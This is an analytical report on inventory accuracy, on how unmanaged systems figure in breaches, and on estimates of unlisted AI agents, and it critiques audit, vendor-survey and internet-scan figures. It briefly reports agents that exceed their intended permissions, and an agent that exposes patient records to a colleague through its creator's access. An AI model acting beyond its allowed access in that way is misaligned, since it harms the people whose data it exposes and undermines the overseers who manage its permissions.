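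The 65% in the retail research is a rate of wrong quantities. Each of those products still had an entry, so the figure doesn't measure how many items were missing from the records. A stock record also has to change with every sale, delivery, theft and breakage, whereas a laptop's entry may stay correct for months. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of the share of an organisation's AI agents missing from its register.

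### Why the rates differ so much

| Check | Comparison | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, 2025 (Federal Reserve OIG) | 1,671 unassigned devices and a monthly count | 1.2% missing | Entry without a device |
| IRS equipment, 2025–26 (MeriTalk) | 32,000 devices of former staff and the returns | 4% listed as unreturned, later just under 2% | Missing device or wrong entry |
| IRS contractors, 2023 (The Washington Times) | 18,454 active entries and contract end dates | 10% | Stale entry |
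| Federal networks, 2017 (CyberScoop) | Expected devices and detected devices | 31% unknown | Unlisted device |
| Federal networks, 2019 (Nextgov) | Manual reports and automated tools | 43% unknown | Unlisted device |
| Retail stock, 2008 (DeHoratius and Raman) | 370,000 records and actual stock | 65% | Wrong quantity |
| NARA, 2026 (NARA OIG) | 25,000 records, checked for blanks | 78% without a user | Incomplete entry |

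The percentages range from about 1% to 78%, but an average would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. Much of the spread comes from how strict the tests were. The CFPB's staff only had to find each device, while NARA's evaluators checked whether the fields were blank. An organisation could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The figures from the federal networks are the most relevant to how many running agents a register might miss, because only they estimate unlisted assets across many organisations, though they are also among the least carefully documented.

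The results also depend on who did the checking. A scan can detect undeclared devices that an evaluator working from an exported database would miss. Inspectors general tend to look where they expect trouble. The CFPB audit followed a referral about the missing laptops, and NARA's evaluators were worried about equipment going missing as staff left. All the IT checks in the table come from the US federal government, which publishes its failures more readily than most companies do, so the table doesn't show whether private firms do better or worse.

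Time since the last update probably matters too. The CFPB, which had the lowest error rate, counted its devices every month, while NARA, which had the highest, used a database that still had errors from a bad transfer three years earlier. But the CFPB also kept its devices in locked storerooms, and NARA's data was faulty from the start, so these cases don't isolate the effect of time. Measuring that would require checking the same list repeatedly with the same test and leaving it uncorrected in between. Even known errors can last a long time. By January 2024, nine months after the date of the list that auditors examined, the IRS had corrected only 51% of the contractor entries it knew to be wrong.

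## How often do unknown or unmanaged systems figure in breaches?

Audits show how often inventories are wrong, but not how often the errors lead to harm. Breach investigators start from the harm and work backwards. Their figures for the share of breaches involving unknown or unmanaged systems range from 7% to over 90%, mostly because they counted different things. Neither figure shows how much more dangerous a system is when it is missing from an inventory.

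### What the victims did not know

The 7% comes from Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report*. A team at the US telecommunications company analysed more than 500 of the breaches it had investigated for clients from 2004 to 2007. In nine out of ten, the team found an "unknown unknown", its term for at least one of four things that the victim did not know about its own systems.

| What the victim did not know about | Share of breaches | Nearest equivalent in a register of agents |
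|---|---|---|
| A system | 7% | Unlisted agent, or wrong owner |
| Data stored on a system | 66% | Wrong entry |
| A system's network connections or accessibility | 27% | Wrong entry |
| Accounts or privileges on a system | 10% | Wrong entry |

The shares add up to 110% because some breaches fell into more than one category.

At most 7% of these breaches involved a system missing from the victim's list, but about 90% involved a relevant gap if the list also had to record each system's data, connections and accounts. Most of the "unknown unknowns" were therefore missing details about known systems. A register that recorded only agents' names and owners would do little about the equivalent problems with agents.

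Even the 7% is probably too high for systems that nobody had listed, because Verizon included systems that were unknown only to the affected business group. Another department may have known about them. Verizon said unclear ownership and poor communication made such cases worse. However, none of the four categories covers unknown software, which was the gap that mattered at Equifax.

Verizon believed unknown data was so common because organisations match a system's protection to the sensitivity of the data they think it holds. Suppose a developer copies customer records to a test server to track down a bug, then forgets to delete them. The server is in the inventory and gets all the protection prescribed for a test server, but that is not enough for customer records. Unknown connections often involved business partners. Someone had hurriedly set up a link or an account to meet a business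 need, and nobody removed it afterwards.

It is less clear how many of the breaches these gaps caused. Verizon sometimes wrote that an unknown "contributed" to a breach and sometimes only that it was "present". It also had no comparison group. Most large companies probably have forgotten data on some server, and an equally thorough search of companies without a breach might have found unknown data at two thirds of them as well.

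Verizon began collecting a standard set of facts about each case only in 2007. For older cases, it used the files it still had and interviewed the investigators, who might well have remembered a forgotten server more vividly than a documented one.

Other failures were far more common than unknown systems. In 82% of cases, the victim had information that would have revealed the breach if anyone had examined it more diligently. In 59%, the victim had security policies for the system but had not put them into practice. Only 22% of breaches exploited a vulnerability, so at most that share could have happened because a system was missing from the inventory and therefore went unpatched. Where attackers did use a known vulnerability, a patch had usually been available for at least six months, so an accurate inventory could have helped the victim apply it in time. Verizon did not report how many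 of the unpatched systems were missing from an inventory.

### Unmanaged does not mean unlisted

The figures around 90% concern ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. Microsoft (2024) reported that over 90% of attacks that reached the ransom stage used unmanaged devices, either to get in or for remote encryption. In remote encryption, the attacker runs the encryption program on one machine to encrypt files on others over the network. An unmanaged device suits this because it has no security software to stop the program.

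Microsoft's earlier figures were lower. Basha (2022), writing for Microsoft, reported that 71% of "human operated" ransomware cases, in which a person directs the intrusion, began at an unmanaged device, usually one that faced the internet. A post on the forum of ISC2, a professional body for security staff, quotes the *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2023* as saying that 80–90% of successful ransomware compromises began at unmanaged devices.

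The rise from 71% to over 90% may reflect a change in definition. The 2022 and 2023 figures counted attacks that started at an unmanaged device, whereas the 2024 figure also included attacks that used one only for encryption. That could make a large difference, because Microsoft's *The State of Cybercrime*, a chapter of its 2023 report, found remote encryption in 60% of human-operated attacks. Some coverage has missed this distinction. A Microsoft slide gives the share as 92% of successful attacks that "leveraged" an unmanaged device, but Cybersecurity Dive (2024), a trade publication, reported that 92% "originated from" one.

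The 92% figure describes attacks up to June 2024 and may no longer hold. The ransomware section of the next annual report (Microsoft, 2025) does not give a share for unmanaged devices. The key figures in Microsoft's (2026) summary of the latest report don't include one either, although Microsoft lists "asset visibility" first among defenders' needs.

In the 2025 report, Microsoft's incident responders found that attackers got in through phishing or other deception in 28% of breaches, unpatched web-facing systems in 18% and exposed remote-access services in 12%. A better list of systems would not stop an employee from falling for a phishing email. It might help with the other two routes, which together account for 30% of breaches, but some of those systems were surely already listed and were just unpatched or badly configured. Unlisted systems could also matter later in an attack, when the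 intruder is looking for somewhere to work unobserved.

Microsoft's *Detect devices with device discovery* uses "unmanaged" fairly narrowly, for workstations, servers and mobile devices that nobody has yet connected to Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product, and for network equipment such as routers. If Microsoft's ransomware figures use the same definition, they might count a computer as unmanaged when it runs another company's security software.

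Many unmanaged devices are listed in an inventory. Microsoft's *Device discovery* describes a product that finds unmanaged devices by watching network traffic and probing the network, then adds them to the device inventory. Microsoft labels them "Can be onboarded", "Unsupported" or "Insufficient info". An old machine that cannot run the software could stay in the inventory for years, accurately recorded but unmanaged.

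Microsoft blurred this difference in a post introducing the discovery feature. It used Equifax as an example of a breach through an unmanaged server and wrote that the people responsible for security were "basically unaware of its existence". That goes further than the investigators' accounts, in which Equifax overlooked the portal's software, not the portal itself.

An unlisted device is nearly always unmanaged too, since staff can hardly manage a machine they don't know about, but unmanaged devices are often listed. The 92% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of successful ransomware attacks that used an unlisted device, and the true share could be far lower.

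### A share of breaches is not a risk

The share of attacks that involve unmanaged devices depends partly on how many such devices there are, so even with a perfect definition, it would not show how dangerous each one is. If nine out of ten burglaries happen in houses without alarms, and nine out of ten houses have no alarm, the burglaries are no evidence that alarms help.

Suppose a company has 1,000 devices and suffers 100 attacks, 90 of them through unmanaged devices. Assume each attack uses only one device, although a real ransomware attack may use several. The relative risk is the number of attacks per unmanaged device divided by the number per managed device.

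| Unmanaged devices | Attacks per unmanaged device | Attacks per managed device | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10% of the fleet) | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9 | 10 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.011 | 81 |
| 500 (50%) | 90 ÷ 500 = 0.18 | 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 | 9 |
| 900 (90%) | 90 ÷ 900 = 0.1 | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 | 1 |

In general, if unmanaged devices account for a share *a* of attacks and a share *f* of the fleet:

Relative risk = (*a* ÷ *f*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *f*))

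The same 90% is compatible with an unmanaged device being 81 times as risky as a managed one, or no riskier at all.

Verizon's 7% is just as hard to interpret without knowing what share of the victims' systems were unknown. If the share was 1%, an unknown system would be about 7.5 times as risky as a known one. If it was 7%, the risks would be equal. If it was 31%, the share of unknown devices implied by the 2017 figures for US federal agencies, an unknown system would be only about a sixth as risky. The last result is possible because the federal scans found televisions and thermostats, which hold little worth stealing. But shops and restaurants in 2004–07 were very different from federal agencies in 2017, so the calculation shows only how much the answer depends on the missing share. Any survey of AI agent incidents has the same weakness if it reports how many incidents involved an unlisted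 agent but not how many agents were unlisted.

Microsoft (2021) stated that users were 71% more likely to be infected on an unmanaged device, which is a relative risk of 1.71. Basha's 71% is a share of attacks, and the match between the two numbers seems to be a coincidence.

A relative risk of 1.71 is much smaller than most readers would guess from a headline about 90% of attacks. With a relative risk of 1.71, unmanaged devices would account for 90% of infections only if they made up about 84% of all devices. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 1.71 covers infections in general and the 90% covers only successful ransomware attacks. Security software may do more to stop an intruder from encrypting a network than to stop malicious software from arriving. Microsoft was also introducing a feature for finding unmanaged devices when it gave the 1.71 figure, so it had a commercial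 reason to choose a striking number.

### Which attacks get counted

Investigators and security companies see only some breaches, and their customers are not a random sample. More than half of Verizon's cases came from retail or from food and beverage companies, and 84% involved payment card data. Verizon acknowledged that an organisation is more likely to pay for a forensic investigation after a network intrusion than after losing a laptop. Lost equipment, a common cause of stale or wrong inventory entries, would therefore rarely appear in its figures.

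In a follow-up analysis of the same cases, Verizon (2008) found that unknown systems, data, connections and privileges were far less common in breaches at financial companies than in other industries. High-tech companies had trouble keeping track of their information and system settings. If Verizon had investigated more banks and fewer restaurants, its overall figure would probably have been lower than nine in ten.

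Verizon attributed the financial companies' lower share to better knowledge of their assets. That may be right, but these companies also faced a greater risk from insiders, which alone could reduce the share. If a group of companies has 100 breaches, 90 of which involve something unknown, and dishonest employees then cause another 80 using known systems, the share falls from 90% to 50%, even though the companies' asset lists haven't improved.

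The contrast is even sharper within Microsoft's 2025 report. Microsoft's incident responders, whom customers call in to deal with a breach, traced 18% of cases to unpatched web-facing systems. But exploited vulnerabilities made up only 1% of entry methods in the attacks that Defender Experts, Microsoft's monitoring service, reported to its customers. This is probably because the service mostly detects attacks on devices that already run Microsoft's security software, while the responders also see what happens elsewhere on the network. The two categories are not identical, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

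Microsoft's figure of over 90% also depends on how well defences work, because it excludes attacks that security software stopped before the ransom stage. Suppose criminals make 500 attempts through managed devices and 500 through unmanaged ones. If 5% of the attempts through managed devices succeed and 50% of those through unmanaged devices do, there are 25 successful attacks through managed devices and 250 through unmanaged ones. Unmanaged devices then account for 91% of successful attacks, even though only half of all attempts went through them.

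Now suppose the software improves, so that only 1% of attempts through managed devices succeed. That leaves five successful attacks through managed devices and the same 250 through unmanaged ones. Fewer attacks succeed overall, and nothing about the unmanaged devices has changed, but their share of successful attacks rises from 91% to 98%, which could be mistaken for a worsening problem.

Something similar probably happened in Microsoft's data. Among organisations that encountered ransomware, the share that ended up with encrypted files fell more than threefold between July 2022 and June 2024. Microsoft credits software that interrupts attacks automatically, which presumably works best on devices that run it. But the number of attacks that reached encryption still rose, by 102% in 2023–24 and by another 7% the following year.

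The difference between 5% and 50% in the example is a strong reason to manage more devices, but the benefit comes from the security software, and listing a device would not by itself provide it. Managed devices have gaps too. In 30% of the human-operated ransomware incidents that Microsoft observed in 2024–25, attackers got past antivirus software by using exclusions, which are files or folders that IT staff have told it not to scan. A list that records antivirus as installed on such a machine would be correct but would give a false sense of safety.

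### Figures with a denominator

A more informative study would include systems or organisations that did not suffer a breach. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) did this for individual computers. About a quarter of them lacked up-to-date antivirus software, and these were 5.5 times as likely to have an infection, which implies that they accounted for about 65% of infected computers. Nobody could have calculated the difference in risk from that 65% without also knowing what share of all computers were unprotected.

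Antivirus software probably doesn't account for all of the 5.5 figure. People who let their antivirus software lapse may also postpone other updates or download riskier programs. Microsoft compared protected computers with unprotected ones, so the result is evidence for using antivirus software, but not for keeping a list of computers.

None of the figures from Verizon or Microsoft isolates the effect of an accurate inventory. To measure that effect, researchers would have to record inventory coverage at many organisations and compare how many breaches each one later had. A simple comparison would probably exaggerate the benefit, because a company with an accurate inventory is also likely to have a larger and better security team. Adjusting for the quality of patching and monitoring could understate the benefit, since an accurate inventory is supposed to help mainly by improving them.

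Insurers are well placed to attempt this, because they know about customers who never made a claim as well as those who did. But asking customers whether they have an inventory would not be enough, since the Jet Propulsion Laboratory could have truthfully answered yes. Researchers could also compare organisations with and without breaches by scanning them from the internet, which would reveal some of their unpatched or badly configured servers. But outside researchers cannot see an organisation's inventory, so they cannot tell whether a neglected server was missing from it or was listed but nobody acted on it.

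## How many AI agents are running unlisted?

Most large organisations probably have at least a few unlisted agents, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many, or of what share of running agents a typical register covers. The evidence comes from surveys of IT and security staff, counts by security software, and scans of the public internet. Most of the surveys and counts come from people with something to sell. Much of the scanning is independent, but a scan cannot show which agents are unlisted.

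### What IT and security staff report

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents and controlling their access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

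The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the fullest public wording of the finding. The 82% had come across one or more AI agents or workflows that were news to their security or IT teams. Some of these discoveries may not have been agents, because some workflows are ordinary automations in which no AI model chooses the actions. The headline of the Alliance's press release goes further, stating that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments now, although an agent is no longer unknown once somebody has discovered it. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes the agents as "operating without governance oversight", which is a stronger claim than that the security team had not known about them.

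Finding one unknown agent in a year reveals very little about coverage. An organisation with 1,000 agents could find one whether it had only that one unlisted or 500. If every organisation had 37 agents, and each agent had the same independent 4.5% chance of being one that the security team did not know about and then found, 82% of organisations would find at least one. The survey is therefore compatible with registers that cover about 95% of agents, but also with registers that cover hardly any, because respondents could report only the agents they eventually found.

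In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents. That share and the 82% who had found an unknown agent add up to 150%, so at least half of all respondents must be in both groups. The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence, which is fair if these respondents found the agent by accident. But an organisation with good discovery tools will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and it may be confident because it has those tools. Some respondents who found no unknown agents could have worse visibility than those who did.

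The answers about retiring agents are harder to dismiss. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and just 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. Organisations did better at the start of an agent's life, when 59% clearly documented its purpose. Staff can switch an agent off without a formal process, but if someone deletes its inventory entry when a project ends and nobody stops the agent, it keeps running unlisted.

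The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar survey, with 445 responses collected in September and November 2025. Zenity, another company that sells agent security software, likewise paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In it, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to be much use, and some of these agents may have been on a list, since respondents must have known something about them to count them. The answers about ownership are more informative. Only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was that 26–50% did. This suggests that many registers, where they exist, have incomplete entries as well as missing ones.

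Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced that large firms in the US and UK run 3 million agents, and that 47% of these are "not actively monitored and not secured". The figures come from a survey of 750 people in December 2025. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the average unmonitored share at 53%. The two percentages add up to 100, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

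Gravitee extrapolated the 3 million figure from a survey. It multiplied the average number of agents that respondents reported at their own firms, 36.9, by government estimates of the number of businesses with at least 250 employees, a combined 85,000 or so. Respondents could not include agents they did not know about in either the total or the unmonitored share, so the survey is mostly about agents that IT staff knew of but did not monitor.

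Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for coverage. Nokod sells security software for applications that business users build themselves. Its survey of 200 chief information security officers found that security teams could see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users had built. That would leave 56% unseen, but Nokod does not give a separate figure for agents. It is also unclear how respondents could have known the percentage, because they would need an independent count of everything business users had built, and Nokod's announcement mentions no such count. The survey also found that more than 80% of teams lack full visibility, but that group would include a team that can see 99%.

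SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) describes two more vendor studies and concludes that they agree on the scale of the problem, although they measured different things. Pathlock, which sells access controls, surveyed 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May 2026, and 51% were not confident they knew all the agents in their systems. ThreatDown, a Malwarebytes business, compared the number of AI tools organisations expected to have with the number they had, and found that 74% had more than they expected. Of those that expected five or fewer, 30% had at least 16. ThreatDown's comparison is better evidence because it does not depend on how confident people feel, but it counted AI tools, which can be plain chatbots rather than agents.

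### Counts by security software

Security software can detect agents that the IT department doesn't know about, so its counts should be more informative than surveys. The most dramatic count comes from CrowdStrike, whose software runs on its customers' laptops and other endpoints. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that a Fortune 500 company had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 active ones when it turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery feature in August 2026.

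Although 300 is less than 2% of 18,000, the company's register may have covered a different share of its agents. A company can list an agent before deciding whether to approve it, and it can approve a product without listing every copy. The two numbers may also count different things, because Columbus does not specify whether the 300 were products or individual agents. The 18,000 included coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. If 9,000 programmers each had the same two of these, they would account for all 18,000, and the company could have authorised every one by approving two products.

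CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", the AI equivalent of shadow IT, which would have been more useful to know than the total. It advertises the feature as finding both known and shadow agents, so the 18,000 probably included some that the customer already knew about. CrowdStrike's president used the case to open a keynote speech launching the product, and is unlikely to have chosen a customer with an accurate register. But a count of endpoints can miss agents that run only in the cloud, so the customer's true total may have been higher.

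The CrowdStrike case casts doubt on Gravitee's average of 36.9 agents per firm. If one of Gravitee's 750 respondents had worked at the company in that case and answered 18,000, the average would have risen to about 61. Most respondents' firms were presumably much smaller, but many respondents probably still left out coding assistants on staff laptops, because they either did not think of them as agents or did not know they were there.

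CrowdStrike has also detected more than 1,800 different AI applications across its customers, with nearly 160 million copies in total. These counts give some idea of how much there is to list, but many of the applications may not be agents, and the counts don't show how many are unlisted.

Reco, another security vendor, used data collected by its software at large companies. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 80% of the AI tools had no IT oversight. Data from working systems is better evidence than opinions, but Reco counted tools instead of agents, and a tool without oversight may still be on a list. The share of tools without oversight can also be much higher than the share of users on those tools. If a company has 20 approved tools with 10,000 users in total and 80 unapproved tools with one user each, 80% of its tools lack oversight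 but more than 99% of its users are on approved ones.

Reco also estimated that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, or about 41 in a firm of 100 people. The basis for this estimate is unclear, because the data Muncaster describes came from large companies.

### Scans of the public internet

Researchers can scan the internet for agents without asking permission or relying on what a company knows about its own systems. But they can find only systems that answer requests from outside, and much of what they find is infrastructure that agents use, not agents.

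OpenClaw is the main exception. It is an AI assistant that people install on their own computers or on rented servers, and it can act through other systems they connect to it. Its documentation advises against exposing it directly to the internet, but many users have done so. Three companies have counted these exposed copies. Censys, which indexes internet-connected systems, searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page for *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). Cruz counted exposed copies for the security company Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's count.

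Two other research teams and an independent researcher looked for servers that agents can use. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) report searches for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. An Ollama server may supply the model for an agent or only answer a person's questions.

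| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | OpenClaw copies on 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| Cruz | OpenClaw copies from 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | OpenClaw copies found by SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Padilla | MCP servers confirmed in four scans, July 2026 | 640 |
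| Xu and colleagues | Addresses running Ollama on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that ran Ollama at any time in the year | 152,137 |

Counts of the same software can differ widely without any of them being wrong. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 copies of OpenClaw per network address, so counting addresses instead of copies would have given a much lower total. The length of the scan matters even more. Xu and colleagues saw more than nine times as many Ollama addresses over the year as on the last day, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Some of those addresses may have belonged to servers already counted under another address.

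The count also depends heavily on the search method. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 possible MCP servers from two search engines, but only 28% were live when they tried to connect. Padilla cites a Censys count of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints in May 2026, about 33 times the number Padilla confirmed two months later. Padilla also found that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were gone three days later. But the number confirmed had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before this drop, so the scans evidently varied in how many servers they could reach. Some of the missing servers may still have been running but failed to answer.

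These scans would be poor estimates of the number of unlisted agents even if they were consistent. They can include a hobbyist's copy of OpenClaw, which doesn't belong in any company's register, and exposed agents that companies have listed correctly. They also miss agents behind company firewalls. Xu and colleagues could not detect Ollama servers that used IPv6 addresses or a non-standard port.

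The Ollama data contains an indirect sign of neglect. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues checked how many addresses with a vulnerable version later had a repaired one, and found that between 0.43% and 2.90% did. One would expect a higher share if the servers were on somebody's patching list. However, half of all the addresses were visible for five days or less, which left little time for an upgrade, and staff can leave even listed systems unpatched for months, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's backlog shows.

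Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the MCP servers that required no authentication, which made up 40.55% of the total. Most were for tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold anything sensitive. But one was a company's customer management system, from which anybody could retrieve more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server to be internal, so someone there must have known it existed. The dangerous mistake was about who could reach it, much like the unknown connections that Verizon found in its breach investigations. A register could have included this server and still been wrong by listing it as internal.

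### How much to trust the sellers

Nearly everyone who has published a figure on unknown agents sells something to deal with them. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but the sponsors of its surveys sell such products too. It published three surveys on agents between February and April 2026. Token Security and Zenity commissioned one each, and Strata commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A sponsor can influence the result through the choice of questions without anyone falsifying an answer. A company would also have little reason to publish a survey of its market that found nearly every agent was listed.

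Some of the figures in circulation are hard to reconcile. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike told investors there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that ratio, the Fortune 500 company with 18,000 agents that CrowdStrike gave as an example would have only 200 employees, far fewer than a company of that size would have. The two figures can hardly describe the same thing. Perhaps most of the company's agents run in the cloud, or the 90 includes other kinds of software.

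The findings may still be true despite the commercial motives behind them, and they all agree. Surveys with different sponsors and respondents found that organisations did not know about some of their agents or AI tools. Software that counted them directly found the same, although it often counted other things besides agents. Earlier audits make this easy to believe, because auditors with nothing to sell found errors even in government lists of laptops, which are much easier to track than agents. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch".

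The agreement is good evidence that unlisted agents are common, but weak evidence of how common they are. If every survey has a sponsor who benefits from a high number, adding more surveys does not remove the bias. The academic scans cannot correct it either, because they measure exposure to the internet. The percentages that look most like coverage instead measure what security teams think they can see (Nokod), what IT oversees (Reco) and what one company had approved (CrowdStrike). That company could calculate its coverage by checking each of the 18,000 agents against its register.

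### Are unlisted agents behind the incidents?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The effects included data exposure (61%), disruption to operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). These percentages appear to cover only the organisations that had an incident. If so, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* links the incidents to unknown agents, arguing that teams can hardly secure agents they are unaware of.

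That may well have happened, but the figures do not show it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the incident rate in its press release, article and summary of the survey, but does not say whether the agents involved were unlisted. Listed agents can cause incidents too. In the survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions. Respondents could hardly have known an agent's intended permissions without already knowing about the agent.

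The incident rate was 47% in the Zenity survey, 65% in the Token Security survey and 88% in Gravitee's, although the responses to all three came within about five months. Gravitee's figure is higher partly because its question included incidents that respondents only suspected. In the Token Security survey, every organisation that had an incident reported a real effect on its business. Some incidents are surely harmless, so respondents may have counted only the ones that did damage.

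SecurityScorecard's scan found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw and linked 549 of them, about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the scan does not establish that any of the copies were missing from a register, or that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

Many organisations had both unknown agents and incidents, but this alone does not show that the two are related. Since 82% reported unknown agents and 65% reported incidents, at least 47% must have reported both. If the two were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 53%.

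The Alliance could learn more by comparing the incident rate among respondents who found unknown agents with the rate among the 75 or so who found none. A higher rate in the first group would suggest that unknown agents contribute to incidents, but organisations with more agents are likely to have more unknown ones and more incidents anyway. Incidents could also lead to the discovery of unknown agents, since investigating an incident is one way organisations find them.

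## Why might a register of agents go out of date faster than a list of machines?

Unlike a laptop, an agent has no natural boundary, so an organisation has to decide what counts as one agent before it can keep its register up to date.

### What counts as one agent?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes several things an agent's identity might mean. The model is the trained system, which stays the same until its developer retrains it. A configuration is a model plus the instructions, tools and credentials it has been given. A workload is one running copy of a configuration on a particular machine, and thousands of copies may run at once. Any of these can also carry a delegated identity, which is permission to act for a person or organisation.

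A single workload can handle many sessions, meaning separate tasks or conversations, and each session can start subagents. The totals diverge quickly, as in this invented company:

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Configurations | 3 |
| Workloads (10 per configuration) | 30 |
| Sessions (20 per workload) | 600 |
| Subagents (5 per session) | 3,000 |

Real counts have the same problem. According to Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026), administrators of Microsoft's office software can look up their agents in four places and get four different totals. For example, one counts published agents, while another includes drafts. Orchestry sells a tool that merges the lists, but the lists do differ in scope. Microsoft's count of its own agents is also ambiguous. Its *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reports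 more than 500,000 agents visible across the company. Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026), in *How Microsoft Does IT*, give the same figure for "apps & agents" together, so some of the 500,000 may be ordinary apps.

The best unit depends on the control.

| Control | Most useful unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Model version and installed software | One flaw affects every agent that uses them |
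| Access review | Configuration and its delegated permissions | The reviewer compares access with purpose |
| Monitoring and incident response | Session, including its subagents | Investigators need to know which run did what |
| Shutdown | Workload, and whatever can restart it | Stopping one copy leaves the others running |

A register with an entry for every session would be unmanageable. It makes more sense to register configurations and keep logs that link each workload and session to its configuration.

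Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow home internet connection. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, because one of the AI systems involved had used a defence contractor's network, some of the smaller agents that helped no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart by their goals, and argue that the law will need both. Thin identity is mostly enough for a company's register. The 17 copies could share an entry as long as they have the same owner and permissions and one command stops them all.

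Changes to an agent can also make it unclear whether it is still the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and switches to a different model, while its user still treats it as the same agent. A register that identified agents by machine and model would then contain a stale entry and omit the running agent.

### New agents that bypass the register

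Buying a server usually involves a budget and an order, so the IT department has a chance to hear about it. An employee can create an agent without either. Elsayed and Jones report that non-technical staff now build agents with low-code tools, which require little programming, and that some companies have thousands of agents without adequate oversight. One result is that different people build agents for the same job.

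Elsayed and Jones drew on ten interviews at companies that were expanding their use of agents and a survey of 370 executives, but their one-sentence description of the method doesn't explain how they chose either group. They thank Credo AI's own governance experts, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues. The survey results concern which safeguards executives want. For example, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The study helps explain how agents come to be missing from a register, but it doesn't measure how many are.

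Agents can also arrive inside software that a company already uses. The supplier adds a feature, and employees start using it without installing anything. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Cowork, one of Microsoft's newest agents, became the most widely used agent inside the company within weeks and had 58,000 active users there. Microsoft knew about Cowork, but a customer that reviewed its software once a year could easily miss an agent that spread this fast. Microsoft keeps new apps from other companies switched off by default for its own staff.

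A developer can duplicate an agent just by copying a few files, and the copy may come with working credentials. Even if the original is in the register, people may not think to add the copy, which can then acquire different tools and instructions.

Many agents have no account of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and the rest let them use a person's credentials. In the logs, ten agents with one shared key can look like a single agent, and an agent that uses an employee's account can look like the employee.

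Entries can also become wrong because agents usually run with their creators' access, as Elsayed and Jones found. A healthcare interviewee pointed out that if someone who can see patient records shares an agent with a colleague who can't, the colleague can see the records through the agent. An agent's access can therefore grow when its creator is promoted, even though nobody has changed the agent or has any reason to update its entry.

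### Entries that stop being true

The best measurements of how often agents change come from open-source programming projects, where developers keep a coding agent's standing instructions in a text file. *Agent READMEs* (2025) covers 2,303 of these files, written for three coding agents, in 1,925 projects. Developers had edited 59% to 67% of the files more than once, depending on the agent. The median gap between edits was about one day for two of the agents and three days for the third. In a sample of 100 edits, 92 changed the instructions and the other eight were maintenance, such as reformatting.

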